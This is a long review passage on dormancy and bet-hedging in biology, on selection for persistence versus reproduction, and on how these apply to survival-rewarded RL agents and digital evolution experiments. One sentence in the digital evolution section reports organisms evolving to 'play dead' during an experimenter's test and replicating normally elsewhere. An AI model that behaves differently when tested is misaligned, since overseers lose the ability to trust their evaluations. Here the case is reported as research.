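### Which way of switching grows fastest

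Lennon and colleagues collect results on which strategy gives the highest long-run growth when conditions alternate between good and bad. Switching in response to conditions does best when the environment changes slowly, and switching at random does best when it fluctuates moderately. If conditions flip almost every generation, the best strategy is to go dormant in good conditions and become active in bad ones, because a good generation is usually followed by a bad one. Where conditions are good most of the time, a population does best without dormancy.

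*A branching process model for dormancy and seed banks* (Blath, Hermann and Slowik, 2020) gives a worked example. (Blath also co-wrote the review, so the two sources are not independent.) In a branching process, each individual leaves a random number of offspring independently of the others. In this example, an active individual leaves an average of 4 offspring in a healthy generation and 0.2 in a harsh one, while a dormant individual has an 80% chance of surviving either kind of generation. All strategies produce the same average number of offspring and differ only in how many of them are dormant. A population that never goes dormant produces only active offspring, and one that switches at random produces half active and half dormant offspring.

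The table converts their results into growth factors per generation. A population with a factor below 1 dies out. In the last row, the harsh generations are milder, with 0.8 offspring instead of 0.2.

| Average length of healthy and harsh spells, in generations | Never sleeps | Responsive | Random | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 0.54 | **1.12** | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.89 | 0.85 | **1.10** | 0.85 |
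| 1.25 and 1.7 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.98 | **1.01** |
| 1.25 and 6.7, mild | **1.03** | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In each row, only one strategy avoids extinction. The responsive population always reacts to a change one generation late. When harsh conditions begin, its active members leave 0.2 offspring each, whereas dormant ones would have survived at a rate of 0.8. When good conditions return, its dormant members spend a generation waking up instead of leaving 4 offspring. Together, the two delays cut the population to a twentieth of what it would have been had it switched instantly. The population can survive this loss once every 15 generations, but not once every four.

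In the last row, dormancy fails because it gives no protection in harsh generations and slows growth in healthy ones. In a harsh generation, an active individual replaces itself with 0.8 offspring, and a dormant one survives with probability 0.8.

Random switchers lose the most growth when dormant offspring require more resources. If a dormant offspring requires twice the resources of an active one, the formulas in Blath and colleagues give random switching in the second row a growth of 0.90 instead of 1.10, and the population dies out. Growth under responsive switching in the first row falls only from 1.12 to 1.07. Random switchers produce dormant offspring in every generation, whereas responsive switchers produce them only when harsh conditions begin. The range of environments in which random switching is best therefore shrinks as dormant offspring require more resources.

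A population can also hedge between rules. When healthy spells last 2.5 generations and harsh ones last 3.3, all the strategies in the table die out. But a population grows by about 2% a generation if each newborn follows the responsive rule with probability 5/6 and the reverse rule with probability 1/6.

Dormancy has none of these advantages in a constant environment. Blath and colleagues prove that if conditions are always good enough for growth, a dormancy trait that brings no extra offspring lowers a population's chance of surviving indefinitely. If conditions are always too harsh for growth, every population dies out, but one with dormancy can last longer. Ranking populations by time to extinction would then favour the one with dormancy, even though it also dies out.

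### What a signal is worth

Cohen's model can quantify the value of a forecast. The worked example assumed that half of all years are good, that the yield in a good year is 10, and that 90% of dormant seeds survive. Without a forecast, the best growth was 1.57-fold a year.

Now suppose that every seed receives the same forecast before the season, and that the forecast is right 80% of the time. The chance of a good year is then 0.8 after a good forecast and 0.2 after a bad one. With these values, the earlier formula gives a best germination fraction of 78% after a good forecast and 12% after a bad one. The population then grows as follows.

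| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| After a good forecast | 8.0 | 0.198 |
| After a bad forecast | 2.0 | 0.791 |

Both forecasts are equally common, so the average yearly change in the logarithm of the population is

½ (0.8 log 8.0 + 0.2 log 0.198) + ½ (0.2 log 2.0 + 0.8 log 0.791) ≈ 0.645,

which corresponds to 1.91-fold growth a year. Without the signal, the figure was 0.453. The signal therefore adds about 0.193.

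The same number can be calculated without considering seeds. In *The fitness value of information*, Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) measure uncertainty about the season by its entropy, −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the possible kinds of season and p is the probability of each. When good and bad years are equally likely, the entropy is log 2, or 0.693. After a forecast that is right 80% of the time, it falls to −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2, or 0.500. The mutual information between signal and season is the average amount by which the signal reduces the entropy, here 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193.

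The gain equals the mutual information as long as hedging remains the best strategy both with and without the signal. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that otherwise the mutual information is only an upper limit on the gain.

| Signal is right | Germinate after a good forecast | Germinate after a bad forecast | Yearly growth factor | Gain in log growth | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
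| 50% | 45% | 45% | 1.57 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 56% | 34% | 1.60 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 80% | 78% | 12% | 1.91 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 90% | 89% | 1% | 2.27 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 0.646 | 0.693 |

In this example the two differ once the signal is right more than 91% of the time. Beyond that point, no seed should germinate after a signal of a bad year. Germination cannot fall below zero, so some of the information in a more reliable signal has no use. With a perfect signal, the population grows tenfold in good years and shrinks to 0.9 of its size in bad ones, giving a geometric mean growth factor of √(10 × 0.9), or 3.0.

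A weak signal, right 60% of the time, raises yearly growth by only 2%. Sensing also takes resources, and Lennon and colleagues list the receptors, the molecules that relay the signal and the energy to run them. Sensing would cancel out the benefit of the 80% signal if it lowered both seed yield and seed survival by about 17%.

An organism uses resources to maintain a sensor in every generation but benefits from it mainly when conditions change. If changes are very rare, occasional random switching can waste fewer resources than constant sensing. Whether responsive switching succeeds in slowly changing environments therefore depends on how many resources sensing uses, and Blath and colleagues assume it uses none.

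Seeds may also get information simply from their own age. Law and Xue simulated plants in a climate where bad spells usually lasted about five years. The best strategy was for young dormant seeds to germinate rarely and for older ones to germinate more readily, since a seed that has waited several years is probably near the end of a bad spell. Growth rose with the number of years a seed could track and levelled off once that number exceeded the length of a typical bad spell. If each year's conditions were independent of the last, age carried no information about them, and it was best for a constant fraction of seeds to germinate each year.

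Seed age raised log growth by more than its mutual information with the season. The gain can exceed this upper limit because the limit applies to a signal that all individuals share, and seeds in the same soil differ in age.

### What dormancy costs

Hibernating mammals provide the best evidence that dormancy lengthens life and that it has drawbacks. Turbill and colleagues found a fivefold difference in risk between active and dormant months, and lifespans show a similar pattern. In *Integrating Mortality Risk and the Adaptiveness of Hibernation*, Constant, Giroud and colleagues (2020) compared 82 hibernating species and found that those with longer hibernation seasons also have longer maximum lifespans, after allowing for body size, tree-dwelling, flight and shared ancestry. A hibernation season one standard deviation longer was associated with a maximum lifespan about 12% longer. However,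 the result depends on the correction for ancestry, and a comparison between species cannot separate the effects of hibernation from those of other traits that evolved alongside it.

The most obvious drawback is energy use. Deep hibernators cut their energy use by about 90% or more, while bears and badgers cut theirs by between 33% and 75%. A fat store that would keep an active animal alive for 30 days would last 300 days at a tenth of the normal rate, but only 45 to 120 days at the rates of bears and badgers. Young animals born late in the season often cannot both grow and store enough fat, and many die over the winter. In Turbill and colleagues' data, juveniles had a 94.8% chance of surviving a month of hibernation, compared with 97.0% for adults. Over seven months, those rates would leave 69% of juveniles and 81% of adults alive.

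Damage also accumulates during dormancy. Even at the 90% yearly survival in the worked example, only 35% of seeds are still alive after ten years. In the Sonoran species whose dormant seeds survive at 27% a year, fewer than two seeds in a thousand would last five years. Constant and colleagues predicted that if low metabolism slows ageing in mammals, the link between hibernation and lifespan would be stronger in deep hibernators. The link was no stronger when they left out shallow hibernators, but this was a weak test because it removed only nine species.

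Predators can still find dormant animals that hide. Badgers dig up hibernating ground squirrels, and great tits have occasionally killed hibernating bats. Dormant animals struggle to escape once found.

Missed reproduction is a larger disadvantage of dormancy. Among rodents under 100 grams, hibernating species produce an average of 7.9 young a year, while other species produce 14.3. Some of that gap may come from slower breeding that evolved together with longer lives, rather than from time lost to hibernation.

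Finally, an organism can wake at the wrong time. Waking too early exposes it to the conditions it was avoiding, while waking too late loses growth to competitors that are already active. When cells wake at random, some make each error. If persisters wake at a constant rate after an average wait of ten hours, 39% wake within five hours and 14% are still dormant after twenty. Lennon and colleagues describe the scout hypothesis, in which early wakers may help the rest of a microbial population. A few cells wake at random and sample the environment. They release signals that wake the others if conditions are good, and otherwise die or go dormant again.

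## Selecting for persistence and selecting for reproduction

In the worked example of Cohen's model, 90% of dormant seeds survive each year, so a seed that never germinates lasts ten years on average, whereas one that germinates becomes a plant that dies within the year. Selection based only on how long each seed lasts would therefore favour seeds that never germinate.

Selection for number of descendants gives the opposite result. A population might start with 1,000 seeds of a type that never germinates and 1,000 of a type in which 45% germinate each year. If five of the next ten years are good, about 350 of the permanently dormant seeds will be left, while the other type will have about 92,000. The dormant type falls from half of all seeds to 0.4%, although its seeds last about five times as long.

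The result also depends on whether selection is for the survival of individuals or of lines. The last of the 1,000 permanently dormant seeds dies after about 70 years on average, which ends that line. The other line keeps growing, although its individual seeds are short-lived. In this example, selection for the survival of lines would therefore favor the same line as selection for descendants. An agent rewarded for each step it stays alive is like a single seed, because its reward depends on how long one run lasts.

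### Selection without reproduction

Many biologists summarise natural selection with a recipe that Richard Lewontin published in 1970: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring tend to inherit the differences. In *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025), the biologist W. Ford Doolittle proposes adding differential persistence to the recipe. An entity's resemblance to its earlier self would then take the place of inheritance. Doolittle wants to reconcile natural selection with the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life regulates conditions on Earth for its own benefit. There is only one biosphere and it has no offspring, so by the usual recipe natural selection cannot have adapted it to anything.

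The basic argument applies to more than planets. Doolittle points out that selection can make some types more common either because those types multiply or because the others disappear. Suppose 500 objects each have a 90% chance of surviving each year, another 500 have a 50% chance, and none of them reproduces. After ten years, about 174 of the durable objects remain and probably none of the fragile ones, so durable objects have gone from half of the collection to nearly all of it.

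But the collection has also lost 326 durable objects, and none of the survivors is better than the best objects at the start. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". If nothing multiplies, a type's share of the collection can grow only while the collection shrinks, and a useful change in one object never spreads to others.

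Doolittle's entities can change as they age, which partly answers this. An entity that happens to acquire a protective trait will probably outlast the rest, so the survivors become more durable over time. In a simple model from *Alternative mechanisms for Gaia* (Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018), selection by survival alone could raise a biosphere's chance of surviving, compared with biospheres that survived by pure chance.

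Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept that persistence alone can be a form of natural selection, but only in a population whose members vary. They argue that without reproduction, such selection can explain why a trait remains or becomes more common, but not how the trait originated. They borrow the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a school class in which every child is good at music. Years of lessons would explain why these particular children play well, whereas a music exam for admission would explain why the class contains these children and not others. Darwinian explanations are like the exam, and a history of one biosphere changing over time is like the lessons.

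We also cannot tell selection from luck with a single entity. Hermida and Okasha compare this to tossing a biased coin once and getting heads, when nobody can say whether the bias was responsible. Similarly, an active agent with a hazard of 1% per step has a 37% chance of lasting 100 steps, so one inactive agent that lasts 100 steps is very weak evidence that inactivity protected it.

Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, consider the argument over the word "Darwinian" a distraction. They call selection by survival "(almost) a tautological observation", since survivors have whatever enabled them to survive, and think it becomes informative only when the surviving entities also change. For explaining inactivity, too, the traits each process accumulates matter more than whether the process is called Darwinian. Sorting by persistence can make dormancy common, but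 improving dormancy through many small steps also requires a continuing source of new variants.

### Static and dynamic persistence

Selection for persistence can favour active systems as well as inert ones. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes static persistence from dynamic persistence. A mineral formed deep in the Earth persists statically. It can survive at the surface without using energy, because turning into something more stable would require an initial input of energy. Stars, hurricanes and living organisms persist dynamically, lasting only as long as energy keeps flowing through them, though their matter may be replaced many times. The paper also proposes a third kind of selection, for systems that can keep producing new functions.

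A dry seed is near the static end of this range, and a balanced pole is at the other end. Selection for survival should therefore favour inactivity when the thing that must last is stable if left alone, and activity when it is not.

Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*, give an example in which selection for persistence favours activity. In their simulation, two overlapping groups of species recycle the same nutrient. By-products of one recycling pathway can trigger a lasting change in the climate that suppresses a species the other pathway needs. The first pathway then displaces the second, in some cases even when ordinary natural selection strongly favours the genes that maintain the second. Neither pathway reproduces as a whole. The first outlasts the second because of its effect on the environment, and the average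 nutrient level falls as a result.

Static ways of lasting may still be easier to find than active ones. Wong and colleagues measure how demanding a function is by its functional information, which is −log₂ F bits, where F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform the function at least to a given degree. Suppose that one in 1,000 random control programs keeps a robot upright for a whole episode by standing still, and one in a million does so by walking. Standing still then has about 10 bits of functional information and walking about 20. If a designer tests a million random programs and keeps all those that last the episode, about 1,000 will stand still for every one that walks, even though both kinds survive equally well.

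Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) refine this account in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*. They regard selection for persistence as a useful way to describe systems that do not clearly reproduce, but not as a new evolutionary process. They also stress that differences in persistence cannot produce cumulative change unless something supplies new variation. In the robot example, selection can produce no further change once every program that falls is gone.

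Thomas and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the origin of life. Durable chemical structures may have lasted long enough for copying to begin. It is equally plausible that fragile structures able to copy themselves spread quickly and displaced durable ones that could not. The second possibility resembles the contest between the two types of seed.

They also discuss seed dormancy, and call the explanation by geometric mean fitness "a standard Darwinian result". That explanation concerns the long-run growth of things that reproduce, so the evidence from desert annuals supports a theory about reproduction and cannot simply be applied to things that only persist.

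### Growing fastest and lasting longest

Ranking populations by growth can give a different order from ranking them by survival, even when all of them reproduce. Biologists have often treated geometric mean fitness as a guide to a population's chance of long-term survival. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) tested this in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, using simulated populations that started with 100 individuals. Each generation randomly faced one of two conditions, which set the average number of offspring. Because the simulations counted whole individuals, a population could die out.

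One comparison used three populations with the same geometric mean of about 0.775 offspring per individual, so all of them were shrinking. Depending on conditions, the first averaged 0.75 or 0.8 offspring per individual, the second 0.6 or 1.0, and the third 0.5 or 1.2. After about 15 generations, the third was the most likely to still exist, probably because it grows by a fifth on average in good conditions, so a lucky run can sustain it for a long time. The first shrinks by a fifth on average even in good conditions. A population in steady decline may therefore need the variation that bet-hedging reduces.

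Okabe and colleagues also compared a bet-hedger with two specialists. The table shows the hedger and the better specialist.

| | Average offspring in the two conditions | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | More likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet-hedger | 0.80 or 0.79 | 0.795 | 0.795 | Before generation 30 |
| Specialist | 0.60 or 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.775 | After generation 40 |

The best strategy for survival therefore depends on how long the population has to survive, but the practical difference is tiny, and Okabe and colleagues needed a million simulations to confirm it. By generation 40, the specialist's average population, counting extinct populations as zero, is 100 × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 0.013 individuals, so at most about one population in 75 can still exist.

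The geometric mean was a better guide to survival in a case where populations could roughly maintain their numbers. Individuals could put their offspring in a steady habitat, where numbers fell by 2% a generation, or in a risky one, where they rose by 20% or fell by 30%. Putting roughly 80% of offspring in the risky habitat gave about the highest geometric mean, and a similar mixture gave the best chance of surviving 100 generations. Geometric mean fitness is therefore a reasonable guide to survival in some environments, although it doesn't measure survival directly.

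The time horizon matters less if success means outgrowing a rival. In *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, Tal and Tran (2020) model two competing lines, each of which succeeds if it ends up larger than the other without first going extinct. They prove that the strategy with the highest long-run growth is the only symmetric equilibrium, meaning that if both lines use it, neither gains by switching. This holds for any number of generations, even with a low risk of extinction. The best strategy for outgrowing a competitor over 40 generations can therefore differ from the best strategy for surviving that long.

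In a small population, evolution can produce a compromise between persistence and reproduction. Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026), in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, simulated up to 100 individuals in an environment that switched at random between good and bad. Active individuals reproduced at a rate of 1 in good conditions and died at a rate of 1 in bad ones. Slow individuals, modelled on persister cells, reproduced at a rate of 0.2 and died at 0.1. Each parent passed on a strategy, the probability that a given offspring would be active.

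The population grew fastest when about 80% of newborns were active, and it was least likely to go extinct when almost none were. Once strategies could mutate, populations evolved strategies between these two. Larger populations came close to the fastest-growing strategy, while smaller ones evolved safer strategies with a higher proportion of slow individuals. Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues attribute this difference to the risk of dying out in a bad spell, which is much lower for larger populations, whereas average growth rate hardly depends on population size.

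Both kinds of selection seem to be at work here. Whenever a population died out, a new one started, and Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues averaged the strategies over the whole time. A strategy that delays extinction occupies more of that time, so populations are selected for persistence, while the individuals within each one compete by reproducing. Their approximate formula has the same two parts. A strategy's weight rises exponentially with its growth rate multiplied by the population size, and falls as extinction or replacement by mutants becomes more likely.

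Even under the safest strategy, the slow individuals still reproduced rather than staying dormant permanently, and they gained more in good conditions than they lost in bad ones. A population made up entirely of slow individuals would have been certain to die out if they had never reproduced.

### What training resembles

Suppose an agent's only reward is 1 for every step it survives, without discounting. Its expected return is its average episode length, which is the sum over all steps of the probability that it is still alive:

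average length = P(alive at step 1) + P(alive at step 2) + P(alive at step 3) + …

A policy can increase this sum only by making the agent more likely to be alive at some step. Inactivity can therefore increase the sum only by lowering the hazard, including the hazard of running out of energy. Consistency from one episode to the next does not by itself increase the sum.

For example, suppose a resting agent always lasts 300 steps, until its energy runs out. An active agent lasts 1,000 steps in a good episode and 10 in a bad one. The two kinds of episode are equally common, and the agent cannot tell them apart in advance. Active agents last 505 steps on average, so an algorithm that maximises average episode length favours activity. Resting has the higher geometric mean (300 steps, against 100 for activity), but this does not affect what the algorithm selects. Hedging by resting in some episodes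 and acting in others would lower the average.

Seeds differ because their yearly results multiply. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) describes a game in which results also multiply. An agent gains 50% of what it has if a coin lands heads and loses 40% if it lands tails. The average over all possible sequences grows by 5% per toss and reaches about 131 times the starting amount after 100 tosses. But an agent that gets 50 heads and 50 tails is left with about 0.5% of what it started with. A process is non-ergodic if the average over many runs can differ from the average along one very long run.

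Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected return even in games like this. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that this is also true of average-reward methods, which are meant for runs that never end. A designer who wants the agent to account for long-run growth has to change the objective. *Beyond expected value* (2025), for instance, adds an estimate of the growth rate, with a weight the designer chooses. A survival bonus involves no such growth, since each step adds the same amount however much the agent has already earned. Yoshida's logarithmic reward makes an agent more cautious about varying risks, but only because the logarithm is part of the reward.

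The training method matters as well as the objective. An algorithm that repeatedly adjusts one policy changes that policy, like the music lessons in Sober's example. A designer who creates many policies and keeps those that last is selecting for persistence, as an entrance exam selects among applicants. An evolutionary algorithm also copies the successful policies. If it copies them according to how long they survive, the designer has made survival time determine reproductive success.

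This can reverse the outcome of the seed example. Suppose an experimenter made one copy of each seed for every year it lasted. Permanently dormant seeds, which would leave no descendants in the desert, would receive ten copies on average, while a seed that germinated at once would receive one. If the dormant type began as one seed in 1,000, it would make up half of the population after three rounds of copying.

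The table lists which biological predictions should apply to an agent trained only to maximise its average episode length. This is an inference from the mathematics of the two kinds of selection, not an experimental result.

| Biological prediction | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Rest is favoured when it lowers the hazard | Yes |
| Rest is favoured more when it uses little energy | Yes, if running out of energy is fatal |
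| Rest should begin and end on cues that predict danger | Yes, if the agent can detect them |
| Growth missed during rest counts against resting | No, because only time alive counts |
| Some individuals should rest as insurance against a bad year | Only with multiplicative growth |
| A lower average is worth accepting for steadier results | Only with multiplicative growth |
| The mutual information in a shared signal limits its value | Only with multiplicative growth |

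Dormant organisms miss chances to reproduce, which is one of the largest disadvantages of dormancy in nature. That disadvantage disappears when agents are selected only for survival time. Such an agent could therefore be much less active than an organism in the same environment, and might never become active again once dormant. But bet-hedging gives no reason to expect the agent to rest in a random fraction of its episodes.

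### When copying brings hedging back

The best objection to this mapping is that bet-hedging might still evolve in evolutionary algorithms. There, copies produce further copies, so the number of policies of a given type grows multiplicatively, even though each policy's score is a simple sum.

Whether selection for survival time favors inactive agents depends on how the designer tests the policies. Suppose an agent lasts 300 steps at rest and, when active, either 1,000 or 10 steps with equal probability, and the designer copies each policy in proportion to its survival time. If the population is large and each copy gets its own randomly chosen episode, good and bad luck largely cancel out within each round. The active policy then averages about 505 steps, compared with 300 for the resting policy, so it spreads.

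Now suppose that all the policies in a round face the same episode, which may be good or bad. The next table shows the scores for one good round and one bad round. The last column is the product of the two scores, because the second round copies the copies made in the first.

| Type of policy | Average score in the good round | Average score in the bad round | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
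| Always resting | 300 | 300 | 90,000 |
| Active in 30% of episodes, at random | 510 | 213 | 108,630 |

The mixed type, a bet-hedger that rests 70% of the time, spreads fastest, even though constant activity would give the longest average episode. Okabe and colleagues also found that shared luck mattered in their simulations, where populations died out more often if all their members lived through the same sequence of conditions than if each had its own.

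The objection is correct for algorithms of this kind, so the mapping needs a narrower condition. Hedging should not evolve if the algorithm averages each policy's score over many independent episodes before copying it, but it may evolve if one unpredictable draw affects a whole round. The exact mixture also depends on the copying rule. For example, an algorithm that copies policies by rank treats beating a rival by 700 steps the same as beating it by one. Running the same evolutionary algorithm with shared episodes and then with independent ones would test the prediction. Random resting should spread in the first case and disappear in the second.

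## Sleep and idleness in digital evolution

Digital evolution, which takes place in populations of programs or simulated agents, is a good way to test how selection for reproduction affects inactivity. This is because experimenters can set how much energy rest uses, let agents do nothing, and see whether inactivity spreads.

The most direct test, in *Evolution of an Adaptive Sleep Response in Digital Organisms* (Beckmann, McKinley and Ofria, 2007), used Avida, a platform on which self-replicating programs compete for space.

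### Programs that sleep until the resource returns

Each program, called a digital organism, occupies one cell of a 60 by 60 grid, so the grid holds at most 3,600 organisms. An organism's genome is a loop of simple instructions. To reproduce, the organism copies its genome one instruction at a time, with occasional errors, then splits off the copy. The new organism goes into a randomly chosen cell and destroys any organism already there. Parent and offspring each get half of the parent's energy.

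Organisms with more energy receive more processor time, so they can copy themselves sooner. In this experiment, they gained between 1,000 and 2,000 units of energy for completing any of five logic tasks, but only while a resource was present. A day lasted 256 time steps and a year lasted 500 days. In the first year, the resource was present all day. Each year after that, the time it was present shrank by 6.25% of a day. By the seventeenth year it was gone, and the population had only its stored energy to use.

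Organisms could also rest. Four sleep instructions used a hundredth of the energy of an ordinary instruction and lasted 10, 20, 40 or 80 times as long. Other instructions detected the resource or read the time. Mutation and selection had to combine these into useful behaviour, and in 37 of 50 runs they did. One evolved genome contained this loop:

1. Mark the next instruction as the place to return to.
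2. Sleep.
3. Read the resource level.
4. If the level is not zero, skip the next instruction.
5. Jump back to the marked place.

While the resource is absent, the organism reaches the fifth instruction, a jump that sends it back to sleep. Once the resource returns, it skips the jump and runs the rest of its genome. These five instructions produce a simple form of the responsive switching seen in starving bacteria.

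The next table follows one population through a day on which the resource was present for the first 112 steps.

| Time step | Resource | Organisms asleep | Share of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present | 231 | 6% |
| 64 | Present | 108 | 3% |
| 128 | Absent | 469 | 13% |
| 152 | Absent | 1,355 | 38% |
| 180 | Absent | 2,111 | 58.6% |
| 204 | Absent | 1,502 | 42% |
| 228 | Absent | 667 | 19% |
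| 256 | Returning | 189 | 5% |

Most of the sleeping organisms woke before the resource returned. Beckmann and colleagues found organisms that began preparing the data for their tasks shortly before the resource returned and went to sleep shortly before it disappeared. Starting early raised the chance of finishing a task in time, and a task finished just after the resource disappeared earned no reward. The five-instruction loop cannot produce early waking by itself, because it ends only when the resource returns.

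The 58.6% figure comes from a single population. Averaged over all 50 runs, a little over 10% of organisms were asleep at the daily peak. That was still significantly more than in runs with a constant resource, where the number asleep changed little during the day. As the resource became scarcer, organisms used the longer sleep instructions more.

Adaptive sleep did not evolve in the other 13 runs. *The evolution of sleep is inevitable* (2016) concludes from theory that sleep-like states will always evolve in variable environments. The Avida runs support the weaker claim that such states often evolve there.

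### Selection against sleeping

To find out why more organisms did not sleep, Beckmann and colleagues repeated the experiment, replacing the four sleep instructions with one that did nothing for one processor cycle and used the normal amount of energy. This instruction became much more common in genomes than the sleep instructions had been, and organisms executed it more often. Selection therefore acted less strongly against wasting one cycle at full energy than against resting for many cycles at a hundredth of the energy.

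Beckmann and colleagues explain this by competition, since awake organisms can replicate and overwrite sleeping ones. Each new organism lands in a random cell, so sleeping and awake organisms face the same risk per time step, but sleepers make no copies in the meantime. For example, suppose organisms in a full grid reproduce every 400 steps on average. Each birth destroys one organism, so each organism has a 0.25% chance of being overwritten per step. An organism that sleeps for 80 steps then has an 18% chance of being overwritten before it wakes.

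Sleep in Avida thus saved energy but gave no protection from competitors. It could spread only if the energy saved while the resource was absent led to more copies later. A lineage that slept permanently would leave no copies, and the offspring of other organisms would gradually overwrite it.

Selection for survival time could favour an organism that sleeps permanently, just as it would favour a seed that never germinates. Such an organism would be as likely as an active one to lose its cell but less likely to run out of energy, so on average it would survive at least as long.

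The result also depends on whether individuals or groups compete. Beckmann (2010), in *Evolving Cooperative, Energy-Conserving, Agent-Based Systems*, evolved Avida organisms in groups that competed with one another. One evolved genome, placed alone in an empty 100 by 100 group, multiplied exponentially at first, but its descendants then switched rapidly from copying themselves to suppressing replication. An organism that suppressed replication alone would leave fewer descendants than its neighbours, but the behaviour can spread if it helps the whole group outcompete others.

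Inactivity can also spread because an experimenter penalises activity. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) describe an experimenter who tested mutants separately and removed the faster replicators, to keep replication from speeding up. The organisms evolved to "play dead" during the test by not replicating, but replicated normally elsewhere.

### Scarcity can increase or reduce sleep

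*Artificial Organisms that Sleep* describes another simulation in which rest evolved. At night, the organisms used more energy searching for food than they gained from the food they found, so they evolved to be active by day and sleep at night.

Caves were dark at all hours, so an organism that slept whenever it was dark might never leave one. A cue that normally produces useful rest can therefore cause permanent inactivity where it is misleading. Beckmann and colleagues reported that the organisms did best with both a light sensor and an internal clock.

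*To sleep or not to sleep* (Acerbi, McNamara and Nunn, 2008) describes a model in which scarce food had the opposite effect from the one in Avida. Agents followed an inherited 24-hour schedule and had to visit separate sites for food and for sleep. They slept less when food patches ran out faster and more when there were more patches, according to *Do androids dream of electric sheep?* (2008), a blog post that quotes the results.

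The two results are compatible. When the resource was absent in Avida, activity could not gain any energy, so it was wasted. In the model by Acerbi and colleagues, agents could make up for scarce food by searching longer. Whether scarcity favours rest therefore depends on how much energy agents gain from extra effort. Because the Acerbi model required agents to sleep, it is better at explaining how much they sleep than why they sleep at all.

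### Reproduction without a score

Many evolutionary algorithms give each agent a score, called its fitness, and copy the agents that score highest. Some experiments use no score and let agents reproduce whenever they have gathered enough energy. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier did this in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), with agents controlled by small neural networks that changed only by mutation. The runs lasted a million steps and were "non-episodic", meaning that the experimenters never reset the world or the population.

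At each step, an agent could stay inactive or move one cell. It lost 0.025 units of energy either way and gained 1 unit from each item of food. It produced an offspring each time it kept its energy above zero for 140 steps. It died after 200 steps without energy or when it was older than 650 steps.

With these numbers, an agent that never eats narrowly fails to reproduce. It is born with 3 units, which last 120 steps, 20 steps too few to reproduce. It would still survive until about step 320. A single meal can add 40 steps, which is enough for one offspring.

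Partial inactivity did evolve. In the run that Hamon and colleagues studied most closely, food was abundant at first, and agents that travelled long distances spread first. After about 200,000 steps, agents that moved little became common alongside them. They stayed near a patch of food and ate only occasionally, which allowed the food to spread into neighbouring cells.

These agents were waiting for food to grow, much like the foragers that paused before eating. The measure of movement may also make them look more idle than they were. Hamon and colleagues compared each agent's position at the start and end of a 50-step period, so an agent that walked around a patch and came back would count as having barely moved.

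In a second run, the population ate all the food patches on the map. Nearly all the agents were travellers that lived on isolated food items, and agents that moved little appeared only briefly, perhaps when some patches had regrown. The population collapsed in the other three of the five runs. Two surviving runs are too few to show how often waiting evolves, but the contrast between them suggests that it requires patches that other agents do not completely deplete.

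Tests of individual agents support this. Of 50 agents from the end of the first run, nine ate less eagerly when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. When Hamon and colleagues allowed agents to reproduce during a test, competition from the new agents raised average food consumption. Later in the test, the agents slowed down and again stayed near food without eating it.

Idling saved much more energy in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024). An agent used 0.1 units of energy per step when idle and 1.1 when it did anything else. Without food, a newborn with 65 units could therefore last 650 steps by idling, but only about 59 if it were always active. In a 500-step episode, an agent selected for survival time could get a perfect score by idling throughout.

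But reproduction required 85 units, so an agent had to eat at least two plants, worth 20 units each, before it could have offspring. Complete idleness therefore could not spread, though agents may still have rested a great deal between meals. Taylor-Davies and colleagues were studying whether parents evolve to feed their young, and did not report how often agents idled.

In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) used a similar world, where agents ate grass and could move or stay put. The table gives estimates, based on the published settings of all three worlds, of whether an agent could live on the food that regrows in its own cell. The estimate for the third world assumes that one unit of grass supplies one unit of energy.

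| World | Energy used per step at rest | Energy regrown per step in one cell | Cells needed to support a resting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamon and colleagues | 0.025 | At most 0.002 | About 12 |
| Taylor-Davies and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.03 at first | 4 |

In each case, a single cell regrows too little food to support a resting agent indefinitely, and an agent needs a surplus to reproduce. An agent that depends on several cells has to move between them, which uses more energy in the second and third worlds. If food regrew faster or agents needed less energy to stay alive, an agent could reproduce without leaving its cell, so the absence of a score does not by itself prevent idleness.

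### Robots that reproduce by meeting

Contact between robots, like energy, can make reproduction depend on activity. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) reviews experiments in which robots evolve while they operate. Each robot transmits a copy of its control program to robots within range and stores the programs it receives. When its own program's time runs out, the robot selects a stored program, mutates it and runs the result. If there is no task score, it may choose at random, but programs that bring a robot into contact with more robots still tend to spread.

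A stationary robot can pass on its program when others drive past. If all the moving robots travel at the same speed in random directions, a stationary one meets about 79% as many others as a moving one does. But two stationary robots never come into range of each other, so the disadvantage of staying still grows as more robots do it. An idle program should therefore disappear eventually, although selection against it is fairly weak while it is rare.

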